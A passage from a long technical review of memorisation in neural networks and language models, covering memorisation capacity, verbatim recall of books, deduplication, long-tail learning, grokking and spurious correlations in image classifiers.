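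The comparison is loose because the size of a file is different from the amount of information in it. Seven terabytes for 15 trillion tokens is less than 4 bits per token. Plain text takes at least 8 bits per character, and most tokens have several characters, so the raw text would fill well over 15 terabytes, and 7 looks more like a compressed size. Plain text takes up so much space because every letter is stored in full, including letters that any reader could guess. The thousandth copy of a licence notice takes up as much space as the first, although it adds almost no information. Similarly, the model's file takes up about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, nearly nine times the model's estimated capacity.

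At one byte per character, 3.6 gigabytes could still hold about 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 271,000 characters in the edition that Cooper and colleagues used. The capacity limit rules out storing the whole training set, but it leaves plenty of room for particular works.

Other experiments give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower end comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. Those models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues note in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can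 a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. On one base model, the adapters stored 2 bits per parameter, which the paper treats as a lower bound because training was short. All these rates depend on how well training worked, so each is a lower bound on what the architecture could hold.

Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too little to see how capacity grows. They trained one-layer networks on random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. For each of 11 datasets, which ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so adding a fixed amount of width multiplied the number of facts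 a network could hold.

The logarithmic result is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter because it concerns only the width of the network. Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table separately. This table has a row of parameters for every name in the data, and in these experiments it grew with the number of facts. No file can hold more random information than it has bits, so at a fixed precision the total parameter count must still grow at least in proportion to the information stored. The experiment does show that a narrow network can use its table much better than earlier training recipes suggested. However, it covers only very small models, and nobody has yet shown the same growth in a large one.

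### Does verbatim memorisation grow with size?

Capacity is an upper limit, and a model trained on ordinary text may memorise far less than its capacity allows. Chen and colleagues describe two findings from 2022 that shaped later work. Tirumala and colleagues found in controlled training runs that larger models memorise sequences more easily. Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family of language models and found that the number of sequences a model could continue word for word depended on its size, the length of the prompt and how often the text occurred in the training data.

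Chen and colleagues tested whether the size effect holds more widely, using 20 models with up to 32 billion parameters from six families whose training data are public. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each type of text. Within families, the share of memorised sequences rose nearly log-linearly with parameter count, so each doubling raised it by a roughly similar amount. Larger models also usually needed a shorter prompt to recall the same sequence, though this improvement often stalled between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

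Highly regular text, such as code, made up the largest share of memorised sequences in most models, but the share of ordinary prose grew with model size. In the Pythia family, it rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. Larger models also memorised sequences made of less frequent tokens.

Memorisation rates varied much more between model families than within them. StarCoder, a family trained only on code, memorised nearly 10% of the sampled sequences, up to a hundred times the rate of the first OLMo family. Its largest model has just 7 billion parameters. OLMo3 memorised a smaller share than OLMo2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training corpus. The share of sampled text is the right figure for comparing models, but it can fall while the absolute number of memorised passages stays about the same. Chen and colleagues found that this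 number was similar for OLMo2 and OLMo3.

A smaller model can memorise more than a larger one if it is trained for longer. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) trained models to generate graphs, which are networks of points and links. The small model was trained on 128 tokens per parameter and memorised 32% of the sample. A model with 3.4 times as many parameters was trained on only 9 tokens per parameter and memorised 20%. In another experiment, where models of three sizes were all trained for 20 passes through the data, memorisation rose with size, from 0.7% to 6% to 8.5%.

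Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step, can have a similar effect. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small specialised dataset. Using Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they measured how well an observer could tell training examples from unseen ones, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. On a dataset of student essays containing names, addresses and other personal details, the model with 1 billion parameters memorised the most at each of three learning rates. When they gave that model a tenth of the learning rate used for the smaller ones, it memorised less than the model with 70 million. Someone comparing only those two runs could have concluded that larger models are safer, when the cause was the lower learning rate.

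Other datasets showed different patterns. In one, each medical case came with an invented patient number, which the model could link to a diagnosis only by memorising the pair. With 20 cases and a fixed training recipe, the score rose from about 0.3 at 70 million parameters to about 0.8 at 410 million and above. With so few cases, chance alone can produce a score of 0.26, so the smallest model may have memorised almost nothing. On a set of invented job applications, all sizes scored about the same. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that size has no consistent effect on memorisation if training stops when loss on held-out data is lowest.

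That conclusion doesn't overturn the trend that Chen and colleagues found, since fine-tuning a small model for several passes is very different from training a large one on trillions of tokens. But it does affect how to interpret the trend, because developers may change the learning rate along with the size within a family of models. A lower rate for the larger models would hide part of any size effect. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter has to keep the data, the learning rate and the stopping rule the same across models.

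### Why do models memorise some books and not others?

An average rate of memorisation reveals little about any particular work. Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training, and tested 14 models whose parameters are public. They slid a window along each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would continue each 50-token prefix correctly. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall in at least one continuation above a chosen probability. These are the results for two books at a probability of 1%:

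| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, yet it had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Most of the models had memorised little or none of most books.

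To check that these were not lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on four books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these books, the highest probability for any other passage was less than a trillionth of the threshold. However, a low figure from the standard test doesn't prove that a book is absent from the model, because a longer prefix can reveal more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

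Smaller models generally memorised less, but size explains only part of the variation. The two Llama models in the table are almost the same size, yet one's coverage of *Harry Potter* is more than three times the other's. Newer Llama versions typically memorised more than older ones of similar size. For *Sandman Slim* at a probability of 50%, Pythia 12B had slightly higher coverage than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, although both figures were below 0.3%. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, Llama 3.1 70B reached 49%, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of about the same size. That comparison is less certain because the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3.

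The most heavily memorised books tended to be popular ones, whose passages are copied all over the internet. Models from several companies had memorised the same famous quotations from *Beloved*. This suggests that memorisation is partly due to repetition in the training data, which developers can reduce.

### What deduplication can and cannot remove

Deduplication means deleting repeated documents or passages before training. In a controlled experiment, Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from their web text, down to 64-token sequences. As the training set grew, a model could exactly continue a smaller share of its training passages, until that share matched the share for passages it had never seen. The remaining exact continuations were therefore due to generalisation.

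Real training sets are harder to deduplicate. Morris and colleagues cut sequences from an already deduplicated web collection to 64 tokens and found that 1 to 2% of them became duplicates. Comparing whole documents also does not remove a quotation that appears in a thousand different articles. Cooper and colleagues found evidence of this in Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books but could still continue passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that one of those books quotes.

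Removing every duplicate would still leave some passages easier to memorise than others. Ghosh and colleagues point out that when two strings occur equally often, a model may memorise one more easily because it is simpler. They instead adjusted the data during training. After each pass, they calculated the share of test strings whose loss had gone up, then left out the same share of training strings, choosing those with the lowest loss. They restored a string if the model began to forget it. This did more than deduplication to reduce contextual memorisation and to even out the loss across new strings.

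Deduplication also can't protect information that appears only once in a dataset if the model trains on that dataset several times. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples containing random four-digit numbers into a training set of 2,000 ordinary job applications. The model memorised the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. They followed the usual rule of stopping training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. The ordinary examples kept improving that loss, so training continued for several more passes, and the model had more chances to memorise the numbers.

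The paper's own remedy uses the two models trained on separate halves of the data. If one model gives a token a higher probability than the other does, a penalty discourages further increases in that probability. In the job-application test, this brought memorisation of the 20 numbers close to the level of an untrained model, with almost no loss of accuracy on the ordinary task. However, the protected model learns from only half of the data.

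## When does memorising help on new inputs, and when does it hurt?

Memorising a training example can help a model with new inputs that resemble it, especially when such inputs are too rare in the training data to show a pattern. It can hurt if the model stores answers it could have worked out from a rule, or stores facts that it can use only in their original wording. Larger models have more room to store examples, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether this makes them better or worse at learning rules.

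### Rare cases and the long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that classifiers memorise because high accuracy requires it. His measure is counterfactual memorisation applied to the label of a single training example:

memorisation = chance of the right label when trained with the example − chance when trained without it

The average of this score over a training set equals the expected generalisation gap. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.2.

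Feldman's argument starts from the variety within each class. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and background. A few kinds of picture are common, but many are rare, and together the rare kinds (the long tail) make up a large share of the data.

Suppose 80% of the pictures from a source are of common kinds. Another 10% are of 100 rare kinds, each making up 1 in 1,000 pictures. The last 10% are of 100,000 oddities, each making up 1 in a million. A model trained on 1,000 of these pictures misclassifies a rare kind or an oddity unless it has memorised an example of it.

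| | Rare kinds | Oddities |
|---|---|---|
| Number that appear exactly once in training | 37 | 100 |
| Accuracy gained by storing one of them | 0.1 points | 0.0001 points |
| Accuracy gained by storing all of them | 3.7 points | 0.01 points |

The training data contain 137 pictures that are each the only one of their kind. Nearly all the benefit comes from 37 of them, but nothing in the pictures shows which 37 belong to kinds that will turn up again, so the model has to store all 137 to gain the 3.7 points.

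Feldman calculated how much error increases, under a more realistic distribution, when a model fails to fit training examples that are the only one of their kind. There are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, and the nth most common kind is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a model that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

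The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. When the training data contains only one example of a rare kind, its label is the best available guide to that kind, even though it might be wrong. For a common kind, other examples show the right answer, so memorising a wrong label can do harm. Feldman's claim that memorising can help is stronger than the idea of benign overfitting, in which fitting noise does little damage.

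Differentially private training provides indirect evidence for the theory. To protect privacy, it limits the effect that any one example can have on a model, which largely prevents memorisation. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a harder set of digit images. In other experiments, accuracy fell more for groups with fewer examples.

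*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 classifiers, each on a random 70% of the ImageNet training images, and comparing those that had trained on a given image with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, even though they included outliers and labelling mistakes, but only by 0.8 points.

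They also searched for single training images that strongly affected single test images. They found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, that depended on a memorised training image of the same class. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had a strong effect, and it usually looked like the test image. This result matches the theory's prediction about rare kinds more closely than the removal experiment does.

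*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used an estimate of memorisation that takes less compute and found that removing the least memorised ImageNet images hurt accuracy more than removing the most memorised ones. Both results can be correct, because Feldman and Zhang compared memorised images with random ones. Removing memorised images can hurt accuracy more than removing a random selection, but less than removing the least memorised images.

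Feldman's proof assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. If the rare kinds in the example above became ten times as common, each stored picture would help ten times as often, but storing pictures would not help with a kind missing from the training set. There is some evidence that the benefit extends to other sources. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) studied image models that are trained without labels and then used for other tasks. Removing the most memorised images from the unlabelled training data lowered accuracy on those tasks more than removing random images, even when the tasks used a different dataset. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that stored rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

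### Why small models keep forgetting rare tasks

If rare cases have to be memorised, larger models should handle them better. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that they do, and traced the advantage to larger models better retaining what they learn from one rare example until they see the next.

They began with small networks that learned up to 32 regression tasks at once through a shared hidden layer of N units. Each task depends on several features of the input, some stronger than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of this kind keeps the N features with the highest utility:

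utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. A rare task makes up the other 5%, and its strongest feature, also of strength 1, has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units uses all of them for the common task, and a fifth unit would go to the rare one. The four-unit network could learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the utilities stay the same. In the experiments, training for ten times as long brought no further improvement.

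Competition between tasks also causes forgetting. In the simplest case, a single unit serves two unrelated tasks. Each rare example moves the unit slightly towards the rare task, and the common examples that follow move it back. After G common updates with step size η, the fraction of the rare task's progress that remains is about:

(1 − 2η)^G

With a step size of 0.01 and 100 common updates between rare examples, only 13% of the progress from one rare example remains by the next one, so the network starts the rare task almost from scratch. In a wider network, other units already handle the common task well, so common examples cause only small updates and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

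To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task's examples for a period and then presented them in a burst, keeping their overall frequency the same. Longer gaps worsened learning at every width, but far more in the narrow networks.

They then tested the idea in language models with 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the first task, the model had to indicate whether one token's number was smaller than another's. In the second, modular addition, it had to add the two numbers and subtract 100 if the total reached 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half of which never appeared in training.

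The larger models learned much rarer tasks than the smaller ones, and they answered unseen pairs correctly, so they had not only memorised the training pairs. Huang and colleagues then measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction). In a model with 29 million parameters, the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which suggests that the two overlapped by chance. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001.

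These results show that larger models do better when the data is held fixed, but the unseen pairs used the same 100 tokens as the training pairs, so the results don't show how the models handle new conditions. Huang and colleagues also point out that adding examples of a rare task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. They did not test larger models, or models trained for much longer than usual.

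### When larger models miss the rule

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) used much smaller experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four language models that read and write one character at a time. One task was to add or subtract two single digits. They withheld the four problems that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5), trained on the other 196, and tested each withheld problem ten times. The other task was to memorise 50 statements naming capital cities. They trained models on each task alone and then on both together.

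| Parameters | Withheld problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | Withheld problems, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| About 5,300 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| About 20,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that a small model has to find the rule because it lacks the room to store every answer, while a larger one memorises. The results of joint training fit this explanation less well. The model with about 5,300 parameters no longer had room for all the capitals, but it still missed the withheld problems. The smallest model got only 31% of additions and 39% of subtractions right, even on the problems it had trained on. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in larger models, even the smallest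 model could have stored all 196 answers, which take less than 1,000 bits, so lack of room may not explain why it found the right answers.

The test also used only four withheld problems, and Barron and White reported each model's best score from repeated tests during training that included those four. When they gave the successful model numbers up to 19, it got 0% of additions and under 5% of subtractions right. They accept that it had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic. The largest model's learning rate was also a thousand times lower than the rate shared by the three smaller models. This can't explain the contrast among the smaller models, but it weakens any conclusion about the largest.

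The experiment shows that adding parameters can stop a tiny model from filling a gap in its training data, but not that large models generally memorise instead of learning rules. Huang and colleagues found the reverse on modular addition, using far more unseen problems and models up to hundreds of times larger. Barron and White also cite earlier work in which a network built with the same software learned to add and multiply binary numbers it had not trained on.

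In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of how memorising can hurt. Once a model has memorised every training answer, its training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to push it towards a better pattern. They find this especially damaging when the model has already learned a misleading cue and memorised the exceptions to it.

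### From memorising to generalising

In some experiments, a model that has already memorised its training set later learns the rule behind the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic problems. A network reached near-perfect accuracy on its training problems while failing on new ones. After much more training on the same data, it began to solve the new ones too.

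In modular addition, for example, a network can fit the same data in two ways. It could store 5,000 training answers separately, or it could place the numbers from 0 to 99 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add by turning from one position to another. The second method needs only 100 positions and also works for pairs that were missing from training. Earlier researchers found these circular patterns inside networks that had grokked, and Huang and colleagues found them in their language models.

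Storing the answers and learning the rule can both bring the training loss close to zero. A leading explanation for why the network ends up using the rule, proposed by Varma and colleagues in 2023, is weight decay. Storing more answers takes larger parameters, while the rule needs parameters of the same size however many problems it covers. The network learns the stored answers sooner, but weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, which over time favours the method that can give confident answers with smaller parameters. The explanation also implies that grokking needs enough training data, because a few answers can be stored with smaller parameters than the rule needs.

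Barron and White tried to produce grokking by training their largest model on the arithmetic problems for 1.5 million steps. It got none of the withheld problems right, and they suggest that memorisation had become a stable state. But they used a learning rate of one millionth and a weight decay of 0.1. In their software, weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step by the product of these two numbers, which adds up to only about 14% over the whole run. If weight decay drives grokking, this run was unlikely to produce it.

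Among the language models that Huang and colleagues trained, only the larger ones grokked modular addition, and only when examples of it were frequent enough in the training data. The researchers suggest that memorising helped these models learn the rule, because a model that retains individual examples for longer can combine them into a pattern.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

A model that has memorised a text perfectly may still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained models on the biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and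 tested them on questions about the other half.

A model trained on one biography per person answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came directly after the person's name. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 682 million parameters and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with varied wording and sentence order. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and putting the same sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

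Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, so it could not retrieve the employer from the person's name alone. With varied biographies, the classifier identified nearly every fact directly after the person's name.

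Varying the text for some people also helped the model answer questions about people who had only one biography. Even without varied biographies, a model whose original training included questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. In all these experiments, the only change in conditions was from reciting a fact to answering a question about it. More varied data and earlier practice with questions solved the problem, while a larger model did not.

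### Do memorising and generalising compete?

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that language models learn general patterns and memorise particular passages at about the same time. If the two were rivals throughout training, one might expect one to develop before the other. The study used versions of the Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. For each model, they compared 64 passages that the finished model could continue word for word with 64 that it could not.

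In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the memorised passages separated from the loss on the comparison passages less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually memorise, almost twice the share for the comparison passages. Its score on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to slightly altered ungrammatical ones, levelled off at about the same point.

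This timing is evidence against a simple sequence in which one form of learning replaces the other. The two could still compete, because processes that develop together can interfere with each other. BLiMP measures only basic grammar, so the result is only weak evidence about reasoning or performance under new conditions.

Eichin and colleagues did find interference for passages that occurred more than five times in the training data. Updates from other text tended to undo the memorisation of these passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. Memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer were mostly unaffected by other text. The interference was weaker in larger models, in line with what Huang and colleagues found for rare tasks. These measurements are approximate because Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates from saved versions of the models instead of recording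 the original updates.

Memorising can depend partly on the same steps as generalising. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised some wrong answers to two-step questions, in which the first step identifies a linking entity and the second uses it. Removing the information about that entity from the models' internal states damaged their correct reasoning and also substantially damaged their recall of the memorised wrong answers.

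Researchers disagree about how far memorisation can be separated from a model's general abilities after training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that standard training entangles them, which limits later attempts to remove memorised text, and proposes a training method that keeps them apart. However, Eichin and colleagues stopped a 1-billion-parameter model from reciting their sampled passages by setting a tiny fraction of its parameters to zero, with little increase in loss on comparison passages. They did not establish what else the change affected.

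## Why can a larger model lean more on misleading cues?

A larger model has more room to memorise the training examples where a misleading cue points to the wrong answer, so it can keep relying on the cue for the rest. A small model must either get those examples wrong or find a better rule, and it may learn the better rule if the training objective penalises the errors heavily. Experiments confirm that this happens, but only with some objectives and some kinds of data. Under other conditions, larger models depend less on the same cues.

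### Birds on the wrong background

The main evidence for the effect comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which used two image datasets. In Waterbirds, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The background is therefore a spurious feature. The bird provides the core features, which predict the label wherever the task is the same. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier has to tell whether a person's hair is blond. The spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people are men.

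Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes very little. Sagawa and colleagues gave all groups equal weight by dividing the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data:

reweighted loss = average of (loss on an example / share of its group)

An example from a group with 1% of the data then counts fifty times as much as one from a group with half the data. The method needs group labels for the training images, but not for new ones.

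On CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer image network from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pre-trained network and then varied the number of random features from 1 to 10,000, much as Belkin and colleagues had done with digits.

On both datasets, average test error fell as the models grew, but worst-group test error rose. The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the networks grew wider, their training error fell to zero and their worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among the models that fitted every training image, the lowest was 42.4%. These large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified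 every training example from those groups correctly.

With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size. It stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, while average error fell as low as 4.6% and 4.2%, respectively. Reweighting therefore helped only small models, and its benefit disappeared as models grew larger.

### How many examples does each rule leave to memorise?

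To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example has a label and a cue, which can each be 1 or −1 and which agree in 90% of cases. The input consists of 100 core numbers, each equal to the label plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to the cue plus noise with a variance of 1. The random-feature classifiers showed the same pattern as before. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error, so the cue was responsible for the harm that came with size.

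Counting the errors made by two simple rules suggests why. The average of the 100 core numbers is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that predicts the label from the sign of this average is wrong whenever the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens for about 16% of the 3,000 examples, or 476. The noise in the average of the spurious numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the cue can be read from it almost perfectly. A rule based on the cue is wrong only for the 300 examples in which cue and label disagree.

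| Training | What decides between the rules | Cue only | Core features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small model | Share of examples misclassified | 10% | 16% |
| Reweighted, small model | Weighted share misclassified | 50% | 16% |
| Ordinary or reweighted, large model | Examples to memorise | 300 | 476 |
| Balanced groups, large model | Examples to memorise | 1,500 | 476 |

Reweighting makes the four groups count equally, and the cue gives the wrong answer in two of them, so a model too small to memorise does better with the core features. A large model can bring the reweighted loss to zero using either the cue or the core features, as long as it memorises the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training then favours the cue because it leaves fewer examples to memorise, since 90% of the data is in the majority groups, where the cue gives the right answer.

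The count reverses when the groups are balanced, and so did the experimental result. With equal groups, overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than every smaller model. On the count alone, the two rules tie when the minority makes up about 16% of the data, or when the cue is made noisy enough that the noise in the core features has only about twice the variance of the noise in the cue. In the simulations, large models did worse than small ones only when the core features were at least as noisy as the cue. The count is only a rough guide to where the change occurs, because a real classifier can combine the cue with the core features.

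*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looked for this kind of memorising inside deep networks after ordinary training and identified a small set of neurons critical for the minority examples. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected the majority.

### Why memorising less means smaller weights

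Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and N noise inputs. As in benign overfitting, when N is large the classifier can fit a single example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to its weights, which barely changes its predictions on other examples.

Each example memorised in this way adds a similar amount to the sum of the squared weights. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the separating solution for which this sum is smallest. The proof compares the sum for the two rules:

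cue only: sum of squares ≤ a + b × (minority examples) / v

core feature only: sum of squares ≥ c × (all examples) / v

Here v is the total variance of the noise inputs, and a, b and c are constants. A model that relies on the cue has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that relies on the noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the data. If the minority is rare enough, relying on the cue gives the smaller sum, so training leads the model to use the cue.

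The full theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and a cue with very little noise. The worst-group error is then at least two thirds if there are enough noise inputs. It can be below one quarter with reweighting, unlimited data and no noise inputs. The simulations produced the same effect with only nine majority examples for each minority example, so the effect seems to occur under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

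The proof also explains why reweighting fails in large models. Group weights change which errors a small model makes, but once the classifier can separate all the examples, gradient descent tends towards the same solution with or without the weights.

Removing data does change the solution a model learns. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples until every group was the size of the smallest one, then trained as usual. On the synthetic data this leaves 600 examples. A model that relies on the cue would still have to memorise 300 of them, while one that uses the core rule would have to memorise only about 95. On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network, which was trained with reweighting on all the images. After subsampling,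 both average and worst-group error fell as model size increased on all three datasets. However, average error is higher than with ordinary training, which reached 4.6% for a large CelebA network trained on all the images.

Another remedy is a strong penalty on the squared weights, which stops the model from memorising. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues made this penalty a thousand times stronger than the default. Large reweighted models no longer fitted every example, and their worst-group error fell on all three datasets. However, small models still had the best worst-group results on CelebA and the synthetic data, and average error rose. The stronger penalty did not help without reweighting.

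The explanation depends on the cue being less noisy than the core features. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may differ in other data. For example, the core features might allow a very accurate rule that is complex enough to need large weights, and that alone might keep the model from learning it.

### Can a better training method fit everything and ignore the cue?

The proof covers only the separating classifier with the smallest weights. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some settings, no method can reliably fit every training example and still choose the core features.

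Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each input has the form:

x = y × (core vector + θ × spurious vector) + noise

The label y is 1 or −1, and the two vectors are perpendicular. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and direction of the cue. In the first environment θ is 1, and in the second it has another value, θ₂. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all values of θ from −1 to 1, including those absent from training. To keep this error low, the classifier must be invariant, meaning its predictions barely depend on the cue. The learning method receives the environment of each training example, but it has to estimate the two vectors' random directions from the data.

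The theorem takes any N₁ and N₂ greater than 65 as the numbers of examples from the two environments, with a total of N. It also fixes a margin γ of at most 1/(4√N), and calls a classifier interpolating only if every training example lies on the correct side of its boundary by at least γ times the typical length of the noise. The second environment must satisfy:

θ₂ > −N₁γ / √(288 N₂)

For some signal strengths, some noise level and some number of input dimensions greater than N, each of the following is true with a probability of at least 99%. Averaging the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives an interpolating classifier. A method that doesn't interpolate can reach a robust error as low as desired. But every method that interpolates with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

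In these settings, the core vector is itself an interpolating classifier that ignores the cue, but the training data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit the data.

In high dimensions, a useful classifier is approximately a weighted sum of the training inputs. Different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the sum can fit an example by a clear margin only if it includes some of that example's own input. Every input from the first environment contains the spurious vector. If θ₂ is 0, inputs from the second environment contain nothing that could cancel that vector, so fitting the whole first environment makes the classifier depend on it. If this dependence is at least as strong as the dependence on the core vector, the two cancel at some value of θ, where the classifier does no better than chance.

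Whether the theorem applies depends on the relative sizes of the two environments and how far the cue reverses in the second. If the environments are equal in size, the theorem's condition allows only a very slight reversal, to a θ₂ of about −0.01. For a complete reversal (θ₂ = −1), the first environment must be more than 4,600 times as large as the second. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a group-balanced subsample, in which the cue is right and wrong equally often. This is why large models trained on such subsamples can fit every example and still do well on the worst group. Adding parameters to this linear model also adds dimensions of noise to the data, so the theorem does not isolate the effect of model size.

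The successful method in the theorem has two stages. The first uses half of the data to compute a separate classifier for each environment. The second combines the two classifiers, using the other half of the data to choose a weight for each. The combined classifier must give positive examples the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, the first classifier depends on the cue and the second doesn't, so the average scores can be equal only if the first classifier's weight is near zero. The method cannot get around this requirement by memorising, because the second stage chooses only two weights.

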